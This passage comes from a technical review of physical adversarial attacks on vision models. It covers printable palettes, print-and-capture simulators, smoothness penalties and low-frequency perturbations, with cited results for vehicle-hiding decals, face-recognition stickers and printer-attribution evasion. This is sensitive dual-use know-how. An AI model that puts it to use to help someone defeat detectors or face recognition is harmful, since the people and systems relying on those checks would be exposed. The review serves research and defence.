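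Three runs per palette is a small sample. If the palettes were equally good, all three runs of one would beat all three of the other by chance in one case out of ten. Twelve results would therefore produce about one false separation, compared with the seven clear ones observed. However, the results aren't independent, because every model was tested on the same six decals. The three gains also differ in importance. DeepLabv3-R101 detected the vehicle in only 27% of the unaltered views, so its 12-point gain applies to about a quarter of them. The half-point gain on SegFormer-B2 hardly matters. The most useful gain is the four points on SegFormer-B0, one of the two models the researchers optimised against.

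The losses on CLIPSeg look worse after subtracting the effect of the ordinary marking. For "a car", the extra success due to optimisation fell from 22.7 points to 10.8, and for "a parked car" from 16.6 to 4.4. On the detectors, the marking alone accounted for a third to nine-tenths of the attack's success, so neither palette added much.

The measured benefit of optimisation depends heavily on the control, however. In a separate comparison on SegFormer-B0, a measured-gamut decal succeeded in 12.7% of cases, a plain grey square of the same size in 8.2%, and the cargo marking in 0.1%. Optimisation therefore added 4.5 percentage points over the square and 12.6 over the marking.

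### Testing the explanation

A printable palette has fewer and duller colours than the cube, and Shrestha and colleagues suspected that this had helped by steering the optimisation towards patterns a distant camera can pick up. To test this, they optimised eleven more decals against the same models, changing only the palette, and measured their success on SegFormer-B0. One set kept eight colours and varied their saturation, another varied the number of colours, and a third kept the lightness and approximate saturation of the original eight but chose the hues at random.

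| Palette | Colours | Average saturation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gamut, new run | 8 | 32.8 | 15.1% |
| Half the saturation | 8 | 16.4 | 10.3% |
| Higher saturation | 8 | 47.7 | 14.6% |
| Highest saturation | 8 | 58.6 | 14.2% |
| Fewer colours from the chart | 3 | 31.9 | 11.0% |
| Fewer colours from the chart | 5 | 31.7 | 11.9% |
| More colours from the chart | 16 | 34.0 | 10.7% |
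| More colours from the chart | 32 | 33.7 | 12.6% |
| Random hues A | 8 | 30.2 | 3.5% |
| Random hues B | 8 | 32.8 | 11.3% |
| Random hues C | 8 | 27.5 | 13.6% |

The cube's average saturation was 54.6. Palettes with saturation above or below that value did about as well as the measured one, although very low saturation weakened the attack, so low saturation can't explain the advantage. Palette size can't explain it either, because success showed no trend as the number of colours rose from 3 to 32. Changing the hues made the biggest difference, with success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%, while repeated runs with a fixed palette usually varied by only about 1.8 points. Hue apparently mattered more than saturation or the number of colours, but Shrestha and colleagues don't know why.

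The table also weakens the case that printable colours work better in general. The palettes of 3, 5, 16 and 32 colours all came from the same printed chart, yet their success rates of 10.7% to 12.6% are close to the cube's average of 10.6%. The advantage of the eight-colour palette may come from a lucky choice of colours. Each palette had only one run, though, so differences of less than about four percentage points are unreliable, and the test covered only one model.

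### Five levels of constraint

Colour is one of several constraints that Shrestha and colleagues impose. They define five levels, each of which keeps the constraints of the level before:

| Level | Added constraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: every pixel is free |
| 1 | No detail too fine for the camera to record |
| 2 | Smooth areas, with sharp edges only where a reference design has them |
| 3 | Colours from the chosen palette |
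| 4 | Colours close to those of the reference design |

The palettes were compared at level 4, where the palette also includes the reference design's colours. Without those colours, the decal could not reproduce the design it was supposed to resemble.

With a 1.2-metre decal and matched settings, success on SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% at level 0 to 0.1% at level 4, while the number of values the optimiser could adjust fell from 196,608 to 378. For a two-metre decal seen from almost directly above, the rate fell from 55.5% to 22.3%, even though the constrained version had twice as many optimisation steps. The second comparison also changed other settings, so it doesn't show exactly how much the constraints reduced success. The researchers ran no properly trained comparison of the levels in between, and it is unknown how much of either drop came from restricting the colours.

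The constraints mattered less when the decal had to work in only one image. In 24 selected views, a separate decal for each view succeeded every time, with or without the level 4 constraints. A single decal for all vehicles and views succeeded in 41.7% of the same views with the constraints and 58.3% without them. Limiting the colours apparently reduces success more when one pattern has to work across different vehicles and views, although these decals also differed in smoothness and design.

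### The printed decal

The 21 physical trials, in which the decal never fooled the detector, used two die-cast model vehicles. The researchers took 24 pairs of photographs, each with and without a measured-gamut decal, and scaled the distances down with the vehicles so that each photograph matched a view from a certain altitude. Twenty-one pairs matched the simulated altitudes, and RetinaNet, the detector, found the vehicle in all 21 of their photographs without the decal.

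The highest success rate still compatible with 21 failures at 95% confidence is

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} = 0.133$$

If the true rate were 13.3%, there would be a 5% chance of 21 failures in a row. At the simulated rate of 12.1%, the chance is 6.7%, just above the 5% cut-off, so the test doesn't exclude that rate. None of the paper's tables includes the 12.1% figure, so its basis is unclear. RetinaNet's average rate in the simulation was about 5%, and at that rate 21 failures in a row would happen about a third of the time.

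The true uncertainty is larger because the formula assumes 21 independent trials, but the photographs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counted as one trial, the upper limit would be 35%. The researchers excluded the one physical success because it was photographed from closer than the simulated range. They estimate that they would need about a hundred pairs to distinguish a rate of 12.1% from zero.

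The test also provides no evidence about the segmentation models, where the measured gamut had seemed to help. Shrestha and colleagues could not measure an attack on the segmentation model because it located the vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs without a decal.

### What printability costs

Many attacks include the non-printability score (NPS) without testing what it contributes. Thys and colleagues, for example, used it in making a patch that hides people from a detector. In digital tests, the detector found 26% of people when this patch was applied, compared with 87% for a patch of random noise. Thys and colleagues tested several ways of attacking the detector's output, but did not compare patches made with and without the NPS.

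*Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) attributes the weak results of its printed patches to the score, which leaves fewer colours to choose from. The patches were meant to make a detector report a stop sign, but the detector's confidence stayed below the required 0.5. The explanation is plausible, but printing, lighting and distance also weaken patches, so low confidence alone doesn't show that the score was the cause.

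An attacker could also accept some colour error and rely on the patch being strong enough to work anyway. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) tests this by adding random colour errors to digital patches. With errors of up to 20%, the success rate of a patch with no brightness limit fell from 89.4% to 83.3%, while that of a patch restricted to about a quarter of the full brightness range fell from 74.2% to 27.3%. Strong patches evidently tolerate colour errors much better than faint ones. But the test probably understates the damage from printing, because random errors partly cancel across neighbouring pixels, while a printer dulls all the vivid colours.

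The 2026 study is the only one of these to isolate the choice of palette, and it found that the effect of restricting colours varied by model. On SegFormer-B0, the restriction did not make the perturbation less effective and may have made it more effective. On CLIPSeg, it removed between half and three-quarters of the benefit of optimisation. These results come from one preprint, with one printer, one simulated city and three test vehicles.

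The comparison also favoured the colour-cube decal, because the simulation showed it in colours that the printer could not have produced. Sharif and colleagues adjusted their files to compensate for the printer's known errors, and later methods predict the printed colours during the optimisation. In practice, printing changes the colours of a patch whose palette is not restricted. Shrestha and colleagues printed only the measured-gamut decal, so the loss of effectiveness from ignoring the gamut remains unmeasured.

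## Simulating or measuring the print-and-capture process

Even a patch made only of printable colours looks different in a photograph, because the paper, the light and the camera all change it. An attacker can instead allow any colour in the file and predict what the photograph will show. A print-and-capture model is a function $d$ that makes this prediction for a whole digital image. Inside EOT, it goes between the file and the random transformations:

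$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(d(x + \delta)))\right]$$

If $d$ is differentiable, the gradient passes back through it to the file. Where two file colours print as the same colour, the gradient between them is close to zero, so the optimiser gets almost no signal to use the difference.

### Mapping one colour at a time

The simplest models change each pixel's colour without looking at its neighbours. The attacker prints a chart of known colours, photographs it and averages each square, which gives a list of file colours and their photographed versions. A fitted formula then fills in the colours that the chart left out. With a second-degree polynomial, for example, the photographed red value is

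$$r' = a_0 + a_1 r + a_2 g + a_3 b + a_4 r^2 + a_5 g^2 + a_6 b^2 + a_7 rg + a_8 rb + a_9 gb$$

and green and blue have formulas of the same kind. Ordinary least squares finds the 30 coefficients. All three file values appear in each formula because every ink absorbs some light of every colour, so changing the green in the file can also change the red in the photograph.

A small neural network can fit more irregular curves, such as the sudden flattening at the edge of the printer's gamut. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) used one to design forehead stickers that stop ArcFace from recognising the wearer. They printed a chart of 512 colours, photographed it from 50 cm in the room where they later tested the stickers, and trained a network with 100 hidden units on the result.

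On the chart it was trained on, the network's mean squared error was 0.0001 on a colour scale of 0 to 1, a typical error of under 3 levels out of 255. On an actual sticker, the network's map cut the mean squared error between the digital and photographed versions from 0.014 to 0.006, or from a typical error of about 30 levels to about 20. The remaining mean squared error is about 60 times that on the chart. Each colour on the chart filled a large, uniform square, but a sticker has fine detail that blurs in printing and photography, and a map that treats each pixel separately can't predict blur.

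The attack did improve. The table gives ArcFace's similarity scores for three wearers, where a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Wearer | No sticker | Sticker made without the colour map | Sticker made with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The sticker lowered the score by 0.62 on average without the map and by 0.67 with it, so most of the effect didn't depend on accurate colours. At 0.328, the lowest match threshold that Komkov and Petiushko cite, the map would change the outcome only for wearer B. The test also included only three people and used the same distance and lighting as the chart.

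In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues varied the brightness of the lamp. Stickers they had optimised only for normal light scored within 0.06 of their usual result in dimmer and brighter light. The map apparently still works when the brightness changes, but they used the same lamp throughout, so the test doesn't cover changes in the colour of the light.

### Networks that redraw the whole image

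A model has to process neighbouring pixels together to predict blur and dot patterns. In *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019) used networks that translate one kind of image into another. They printed 200 ImageNet photographs on an inkjet printer, photographed the prints with an iPhone 6s, and trained the pix2pix network on the pairs.

Pix2pix consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $p$ turns a digital image $x$ into a predicted photograph, and the discriminator $C$ estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph $x^V$. With the usual pixel-by-pixel term added, the training problem is

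$$\min_p \max_C \; \mathbb{E}[\log C(x^V)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - C(p(x)))] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\|x^V - p(x)\|_1\right]$$

The last term penalises the difference between each predicted pixel and the real one. On its own it would lead to blurry predictions, because a blur gives the lowest expected error when the exact position of a printed dot is uncertain. The discriminator learns to recognise such blurs as fakes, so the generator must add realistic detail.

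Pix2pix needs each photograph to line up with its file. Jan and colleagues also tried CycleGAN, which doesn't need this alignment. CycleGAN replaces pix2pix's pixel-by-pixel loss term with a second generator that turns photographs back into files, and penalises any difference between an image and the result of passing it through both generators.

Increasing the number of training pairs from 200 to 300 barely improved pix2pix's predictions. Their similarity to the real photographs, where 1 means identical, was 0.37 with 50 pairs, 0.45 with 200 and 0.46 with 300.

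Jan and colleagues use the trained network to convert the clean image into a simulated photograph $p(x)$, add the perturbation to that, and print the sum. During the optimisation, the model receives $t(p(x) + \delta)$ instead of $t(p(x + \delta))$, so the network never predicts how printing will change the perturbation.

They justify this with a test in which they printed and photographed 30 images four times in succession. Similarity to the original fell from 1 to 0.69 in the first round, then to 0.54, 0.49 and 0.42. An image that has already been through one simulated round should therefore lose less in the real one. Their other measure, the mean squared difference from the original, supports this less well, because it grew by 1,789 in the first round and still grew by 1,392 and 1,444 in the next two.

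For the main test, they attacked Inception v3 with 102 new images, using the least likely class as the target for each. They straightened and cropped the photographs automatically using printed codes, as Kurakin and colleagues had done. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was the target class or the correct one in photographs taken from the front.

| Method | Target class | Correct class |
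|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iterative attack | 0% | 69% |
| Eykholt and colleagues' method | 55% | 17% |
| EOT | 78% | 3% |
| EOT on a pix2pix image | 91% | 0% |
| EOT on a CycleGAN image | 85% | 0% |
| EOT on a real photograph of the print | 84% | 2% |

The simulators clearly improved the attack, but making them more accurate apparently didn't improve it further. CycleGAN's images were closer to the real photographs than pix2pix's (0.28 against 0.38 on a measure of visual difference), yet its attack did slightly worse, and using a real photograph did no better. Jan and colleagues suggest that the simulators' distortions removed features of the original class, which made the images easier to attack. If so, part of the gain came from degrading the picture rather than from predicting how it would look when printed and photographed. The size limit of 30 levels applied only to the added perturbation,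 so the simulated versions could also differ more from the original photograph than the EOT versions could.

The advantage of pix2pix over EOT alone was larger when the print was viewed at an angle, even though the network had trained only on front views. With the print turned by 45°, the attack reached the target class 62% of the time with pix2pix and 33% with EOT alone.

### When printing restores what the attack removed

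Random rotations and colour shifts can leave out the effect that matters most. In *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025) attacked a classifier that identifies which printer produced a page. They scanned pages from a Kyocera laser printer, altered the scans and reprinted them on the same machine. The attack succeeded if the classifier no longer attributed the page to that printer.

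The classifier relies on fine traces that the printer leaves, such as its halftone dots. Printing weakens the perturbation, as in most attacks, but here it also adds more of the traces that the attacker is trying to hide. Plain EOT rotated, enlarged, shifted and brightened the altered scan, none of which adds printer traces. The optimiser could therefore succeed by disguising only the traces already in the scan, and printing then added new ones. When a simulator produces some of the sampled views, those views include new traces, so the perturbation has to fool the classifier despite them.

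Purnekar and colleagues trained two simulators, a Pix2Pix and a CycleGAN, each on nearly 5,000 small patches from 100 printed and scanned images of faces. Pix2Pix needed aligned pairs, so they skipped patches they couldn't line up. They left out a standard CycleGAN penalty that would have taught the network to leave an already printed image unchanged, since a second printing degrades the image further. They then added both simulators to the EOT transformations, each with a probability of 50%, and the attack averaged over ten samples per step.

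They tested 20 documents. The classifier splits each one into 81 patches and takes a vote among the ten with the highest energy, a measure of signal strength. These are the success rates of the iterative attack after reprinting:

| Version | All patches | The ten voting patches | Whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without EOT | 27.2% | 15.5% | 10% |
| Plain EOT | 75.3% | 33.5% | 25% |
| EOT with simulators | 85.8% | 69.0% | 70% |

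A second attack algorithm, Carlini and Wagner's, gave almost the same pattern, fooling the classifier on 10%, 20% and 65% of whole documents. Plain EOT fooled the classifier on most patches but failed on those that mattered to the whole-document result. Purnekar and colleagues noticed that patches with dark backgrounds picked up stronger traces when reprinted, and that overcoming these traces required excessive distortion.

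However, the experiment can't show how much of the 45-point gain came from the simulators, because the version with simulators was also allowed to make larger changes. It could change each colour value by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 102 levels out of 255, while plain EOT was limited to 0.15. The mean squared change to the successfully attacked patches was about five times as large with the simulators. Purnekar and colleagues report no run of plain EOT with the larger limit, though the explanation about restored traces makes it plausible that it would still have struggled.

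Their other test concerned a licence-plate detector, which relies on bold shapes that survive printing. They altered only the plate in each photograph of a car, printed the photograph and took a picture of the print with a phone. The detector missed the plate in 11 of 19 images (57.9%) with plain EOT and 14 of 19 (73.7%) with a CycleGAN simulator. The simulator version again had a larger perturbation limit (48 levels, compared with 16), but the actual perturbations differed much less in size here, with a mean squared change about 1.4 times as large. Plain EOT also did much better than it had against the printer classifier, as one would expect when printing doesn't restore the features under attack.

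### Printing and photographing at every step

An attacker with the printer and camera at hand can do without a model. In their 2024 test on six photographs, Xu and colleagues also ran an attack that printed the images during the optimisation:

1. Print the current versions of the images on one sheet.
2. Photograph the sheet, then straighten and crop the images.
3. Run the classifier on the crops and compute the gradient for each photographed pixel.
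4. Move the matching value in the file by one level in the direction of the gradient's sign, and return to step 1.

A printer has no gradient to pass back, so step 4 treats printing and photography as if they had changed nothing. Shrestha and colleagues used the same shortcut for colours that snap to a palette. In symbols, the classifier $f$ receives

$$f\big(x + \delta + \text{sg}[d(x + \delta) - (x + \delta)]\big)$$

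where $d$ is now the real printer and camera, and $\text{sg}$ marks a quantity that the gradient calculation treats as constant. The loss is exact and only the gradient is approximate.

Blur can give the shortcut's gradient the wrong sign, although Xu and colleagues argue that the sign is always right because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph. Suppose that raising one file value by 1 raises the matching photographed value by 0.6 and its neighbour, through blur, by 0.1. If the gradients for those two photographed values are 1 and −8, the true effect on the score is $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$, so the shortcut raises the file value when the attacker should lower it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect cropping breaks their assumption, since the gradient then goes to the wrong pixel.

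The shortcut still worked well. The table shows how many of the six images the classifier got right after 12 steps. Without any attack, it got five right.

| Limit $\epsilon$ (levels) | Ordinary attack, photographed | Printing at every step, photographed | Printing at every step, original files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

With perturbations limited to four levels, which people can hardly see, the attack fooled the classifier on every photograph. A perturbation can therefore survive printing without being conspicuous, at least for six images, one printer, one phone and a roughly frontal view.

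The method takes a lot of manual work. Each 12-step run needed 13 printed sheets, counting the random starting point, and the whole experiment used 113 sheets and as many handheld photographs. At two minutes a sheet, 13 sheets would take 26 minutes, and 1,000 steps would take 33 hours. More angles or lights would require more photographs at every step.

Projecting a patch avoids the wait for printing. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) project a patch onto an object, film it, use the camera image to update the patch, and repeat. The final attack uses the same projector, so the patch does not have to change medium.

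They began by measuring how much printing weakened ordinary patches. Across five objects and two detectors, average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with the same patch printed on a printer costing about $35,000. They also report that 99.3% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. That percentage is misleadingly high because it counts changes of a single level. Even photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart differed in 78% of their pixels.

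The projected patches lowered detection confidence much more than the printed ones. YOLOv3's average confidence on four objects was 0.14 with the projector and 0.87 with a printed sticker. Outdoors, a different detector stopped detecting a parked car altogether, and its confidence in a stop sign fell from 0.95 to 0.39, although the score fluctuated during the optimisation.

Biton and colleagues conclude that, under certain conditions, learning a patch in the physical world eliminates the loss of effectiveness between the digital file and the physical object. Their comparison can't establish this, because it changes the medium, from stickers to a projector, as well as the method. A projector adds light, which also spills onto the surroundings, and by one measure it changed the image about four times as much as the stickers did. Projecting a patch computed in the ordinary way would have separated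 the two effects, but they don't report that test.

The attack's success also depends heavily on the conditions. In 81 laboratory runs on a model car, the median drop in the detector's confidence was 77% with the camera at 1.5 metres, 16% at 1 metre and under 1% at half a metre. Beyond 1.5 metres the detector couldn't find the car even without a patch, so the attack worked best where detection was already close to failing. The brightest projector worked best, and in a test on coloured cups, pale surfaces worked better than dark ones.

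Biton and colleagues give no running time. Their method needs a still object with a suitable surface, a clear line of sight, and a projector and camera in place during both the optimisation and the attack. An attacker who prints a sticker at every step needs equipment only before the attack, and can then leave the sticker in place.

### Random colour error or an accurate model

Athalye and colleagues chose not to fit a colour map, because a map fitted to one 3D print would have been wrong for the next. Instead, they randomly scaled each colour channel and shifted it by up to 0.15 in either direction.

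Suppose a printer reduces a red value of 0.9 by 20%, to 0.72. A colour map predicts 0.72, and the optimiser can use that value. Athalye and colleagues' random scaling would instead prepare the perturbation for values from 0.63 to the maximum of 1. If the next print reduces the red by only 5%, to 0.855, the map is wrong by 0.135, but the new value is still within the random range.

Simulating printing and capture with random error works only if the real change lies within the chosen range and a perturbation within the size limit can withstand that whole range. It also fails if printing does something that the random changes never reproduce, such as adding a printer's traces. An accurate model works only while the printer, ink, paper, light and camera behave as they did during the measurements, and it also fails when the perturbation contains detail that the model can't predict.

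The experiments don't settle which approach is better, because none compares an accurate model with broad random colour error at the same perturbation size. Jan and colleagues' version of EOT varied only scale, rotation and position. The stickers Zheng and colleagues made without a colour map used random noise but no random brightness or contrast. Purnekar and colleagues varied brightness and contrast, but gave the simulator version a larger perturbation limit. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* recommends paired digital and physical images for changes that EOT can't cover. That is sound advice for a printer's traces, but a wider random range might work just as well for ordinary colour errors.

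Jan and colleagues provide some evidence on the risk of fitting a perturbation to one printer and camera. When they photographed their prints with a different phone, the success rate fell only from 91% to 90% with pix2pix, but from 78% to 68% with plain EOT. With a different printer, the rates rose to 97% with pix2pix and 91% with plain EOT. The new printer had a higher resolution, so this test doesn't show what would happen with a worse one. More importantly, their perturbation never passed through the simulator, so it had little opportunity to be fitted to the first printer's quirks.

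Perturbations that do adapt to a physical setup can become specialised to it. With a limit of four levels, Xu and colleagues' loop fooled the classifier on all six photographs, but the classifier still labelled three of the six digital files correctly, because the perturbation had come to depend on the changes made by printing and photography. They didn't test a second printer, so it is unknown how much of the effect would remain with a different one. In the projector experiments, average confidence was 0.14 through a single lens but 0.44 when Biton and colleagues took the higher score from two lenses side by side. Taking the higher of two scores inevitably produces some increase, but one this large suggests that the patches worked less well from a slightly different position.

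An attacker can also combine the approaches by modelling the average change and adding random error for the variation around it. Zheng and colleagues' full method adds random brightness, contrast and noise after the colour map. To find how wide the random range needs to be, an attacker could print the same chart several times on different days. If the colours hardly vary, a narrow range is enough and the perturbation can be fainter. If they vary as much as Athalye and colleagues' 3D prints did, a precise map of any one print is of little use.

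## Smoothness, spatial frequency and viewing distance

Spatial frequency describes how quickly colour or brightness changes across an image. A slow blend from dark to light has a low spatial frequency, while a pattern that switches between black and white at every pixel has the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold. Wei and colleagues point out that optimised perturbations tend to look noisy without extra constraints. Such noisy perturbations contain a lot of high-frequency detail.

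Ink spread, lens blur, distance and resizing all mix neighbouring pixels, which removes much of a perturbation's fine detail before it reaches the model. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) say that this mixing of colours is why patches weaken when their apparent size changes.

For example, these two grids each contain eight black pixels (0) and eight white ones (1):

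$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&1\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\1&0&1&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If each camera pixel covers a two-by-two block, grid A becomes four identical grey pixels with a value of 0.5, and the pattern disappears. Grid B keeps its black half and its white half.

### Total variation

Total variation (TV) is a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Sharif and colleagues brought it into physical attacks along with the non-printability score. If $p_{r,c}$ is the value of the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$ of a patch, the usual formula is

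$$L_{TV} = \sum_{r,c} \sqrt{(p_{r,c+1} - p_{r,c})^2 + (p_{r+1,c} - p_{r,c})^2}$$

Each pixel contributes according to how much it differs from the next pixel in each direction, and a missing neighbour at the border counts as no difference. In grid A, nine pixels differ from both neighbours and contribute $\sqrt{2}$ each, and six border pixels differ from their only neighbour and contribute 1 each, for a total of 18.7. In grid B, only one pixel in each row differs from a neighbour, so the total is 4.

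Some attacks, including *Attack Anything* (2024), sum the squared differences without taking the square root. The two versions treat edges differently, as a third grid shows. Each of its rows rises through 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

| Grid | TV | Squared version | Contrast left after two-by-two averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard (A) | 18.7 | 24 | 0 |
| One sharp edge (B) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Gradual blend | 4 | 1.3 | 0.67 |

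The usual formula penalises the sharp edge and the gradual blend equally. It discourages repeated changes back and forth, which averaging destroys, but allows a single large step, which survives well. The squared version gives the blend a lower penalty, although the blend loses a third of its contrast in this example.

*DAP* (2023) gives another reason for the penalty: sampling noise can stop a camera from accurately recording extreme differences between adjacent pixels.

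### Choosing the weight

The attacker multiplies the penalty by a weight and adds it to the attack's loss. Bagley and colleagues minimise $2.5\,L_{TV} + L_{obj}$, taking both the weight and the detector-confidence term $L_{obj}$ from Thys and colleagues.

The same weight can have very different effects depending on how the attacker scales the penalty. In a patch of 300 by 300 pixels where each pixel contributes 0.1, the sum is 9,000, and a weight of 2.5 raises it to 22,500. The detector's confidence can't exceed 1, so the optimiser would flatten the patch rather than lower it. A weight of 2.5 is reasonable only if the penalty is an average per pixel, so weights from different papers aren't directly comparable.

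*CBA* (2023) tested the weight physically, with patterns meant to hide aircraft from a detector called SSD. The researchers optimised patterns with weights of 0, 0.15, 1.5, 15 and 150, and tried them on 18 aircraft in a scale model of a scene. With a weight at or near zero, the pattern was too rough and could lose much of its effect in the physical scene. With a very large weight, it was too simple to attack the detector well. They chose 1.5, but the nonzero weights they tested are ten times apart, so the best weight could be several times higher or lower.

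*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also credits smooth, continuous textures with better resistance to interference from the environment. But *AdvScene* found that TV mainly affected how smooth a patch looked, while EOT with realistic geometry widened the range of views in which the patch worked. These findings are compatible because *AdvScene* places patches digitally in 3D reconstructions of real scenes, so its comparison would miss most of the loss of detail caused by printing.

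### Smoothing without losing useful edges

A plain TV penalty also weakens edges that the attacker wants to keep. This was a problem for Shrestha and colleagues, whose rooftop decal had to resemble a cargo marking. They reduced the penalty wherever the reference design $a$ had an edge:

$$L_{flat} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\|\nabla\delta(u)\|\, \exp\left(-\frac{\|\nabla a(u)\|}{0.10}\right)\right]$$

Here $\nabla\delta(u)$ measures how quickly the decal's colour changes at pixel $u$, and $\nabla a(u)$ does the same for the reference design. In a flat part of the design, the exponential equals 1 and the full penalty applies. The exponential falls to 0.37 at a faint edge with a gradient of 0.1, and to 0.05 at an edge with a gradient of 0.3. The optimiser therefore smooths the decal between the design's lines, but can change its colour sharply along them with almost no penalty.

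*Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* (2022) uses a threshold instead. Its penalty counts the difference between two neighbouring pixels only if both have moved further than a set amount from a reference value, so faint changes add nothing to it. One flaw is that the penalty is also zero when every second pixel changes a lot and the ones between don't change at all, as in grid A, because no two neighbouring pixels both exceed the threshold.

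Bagley and colleagues build patches from superpixels, which are irregular regions of a single colour. They describe each pixel by its position and colour, and measure its distance from the centre of each region as

$$D = \sqrt{\omega D_s^2 + D_c^2}$$

where $D_s$ is the distance in position, $D_c$ the distance in colour, and $\omega$ controls how compact the regions are. Every pixel joins its nearest region and takes that region's average colour. Earlier attacks fixed the regions before the optimisation began. Bagley and colleagues recompute them throughout, and derive a gradient for how the regions' average colours and positions respond to a change in the pixels. More regions make the attack stronger but less robust.

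They report that their patches outperformed earlier designs in both digital and physical tests. For the physical tests, they displayed the patches on a screen next to life-sized cardboard figures, which let them repeat each distance and angle exactly. Because they used a screen rather than printing the patches, the results include the camera's blur but not the spread of ink.

### How much detail the camera records

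An attacker can also calculate in advance how much detail will survive. If a decal has $R$ texels along a side $s$ metres long, and each image pixel covers $g$ metres of the scene, the number of texels across one image pixel is

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

For Shrestha and colleagues' decal, $R = 256$, $s = 2$ and $g = 0.056$, which gives $\rho = 7.17$. The decal spans about 36 image pixels, so the camera can record stripes that repeat at most about 18 times across it. The unconstrained decal has 196,608 adjustable colour values, but a 36 by 36 pixel image holds only about 3,900. Shrestha and colleagues therefore blur the decal during the optimisation by an amount that depends on $\rho$, so that the optimiser can't rely on detail the camera would miss.

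The decal spans fewer pixels as the camera climbs. The table lists the decal's width in pixels for the simulated camera pointing straight down, along with its success rate against SegFormer-B0 in nearly vertical views.

| Altitude | Image pixels across the decal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 75 to 47 | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 47 to 36 | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 36 to 28 | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 28 to 23 | 3.6% |

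Shrestha and colleagues consider the decline consistent with the band limit, but the limit doesn't readily explain the largest drop. They blurred the decal to suit a camera at about 40 metres, and below that altitude the camera records at least as much detail as the blurred decal contains. Yet the attack had already lost most of its success by the 30–40 metre band. The whole vehicle also shrinks in the image as the camera climbs, which may change how the model processes it. Each band contains only 55 to 68 usable views of three vehicles, so the exact rates are uncertain.

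### Are models more vulnerable to low frequencies?

Low-frequency perturbations survive capture better because blur and averaging remove less of them. A separate claim is that models are more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations even when capture doesn't degrade them. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested this second claim digitally in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*.

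They used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with its own horizontal and vertical frequency. To restrict a perturbation $\delta$, they transform it, set the unwanted frequencies to zero with a mask $m$, and transform it back:

$$\text{FreqMask}(\delta) = \text{IDCT}(m \odot \text{DCT}(\delta))$$

At each step, the attack computes the loss on $x + \text{FreqMask}(\delta)$ and follows its gradient with respect to $\delta$, so it optimises only the allowed frequencies. For an image 299 pixels wide, keeping the lowest 128 frequencies in each direction leaves 18.3% of the components, and the finest remaining waves repeat about every 4.7 pixels. Unlike TV, the mask rules out sharp edges, because they contain high frequencies.

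Earlier studies had found low-frequency attacks effective, but the reason could have been either the low frequencies themselves or the smaller number of values to search. Sharma and colleagues separated the two by comparing masks that kept the lowest, middle, highest or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of components in each. They used the same attack algorithm, limits on perturbation size and 1,000 test images throughout. The low-frequency mask always worked best, so a smaller search alone doesn't explain the effect.

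Low-frequency perturbations outperformed unrestricted ones against only some targets. The defended targets included the top four defences from a 2017 competition, which processed each image, for example by removing noise or resizing it at random, before passing it to a classifier trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training). When Sharma and colleagues computed perturbations on the classifier alone and then tested them with the extra processing, the low-frequency ones did far better than the unrestricted ones. Against the low-frequency perturbations, the competition's winning defence, a trained denoiser, gave no protection beyond that of the classifier alone.

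Restricting perturbations to low frequencies weakened the attack on an undefended classifier and didn't help perturbations transfer between undefended models. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defended models were about as vulnerable to low frequencies as undefended ones, because the defences had mostly reduced vulnerability at other frequencies. The result therefore shows a weakness in those defences, not that models in general are most vulnerable at low frequencies.

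The advantage also disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Against an adversarially trained model, the success rate fell from 54.6% with all frequencies to 46.4% with the lowest 16 in each direction and 26.5% with the lowest four.

Low-frequency perturbations were also easier to see, though visibility matters less for a patch. With changes of up to 16 levels out of 255, people could see perturbations that used 128 or fewer frequencies in each direction, but unrestricted ones were hard to notice.

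A restriction can also make an attack seem stronger because it helps the attack find a good pattern in fewer steps. On the adversarially trained classifier, restricting the perturbation to low frequencies helped a single-step attack but not an untargeted ten-step attack. Something similar may have happened in the decal study, where success in short runs of 400 steps peaked at the level that combined the band limit with the smoothness penalty. Shrestha and colleagues discount this result because 400 steps were too few to train the less constrained decals properly.

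### One pattern for near and far

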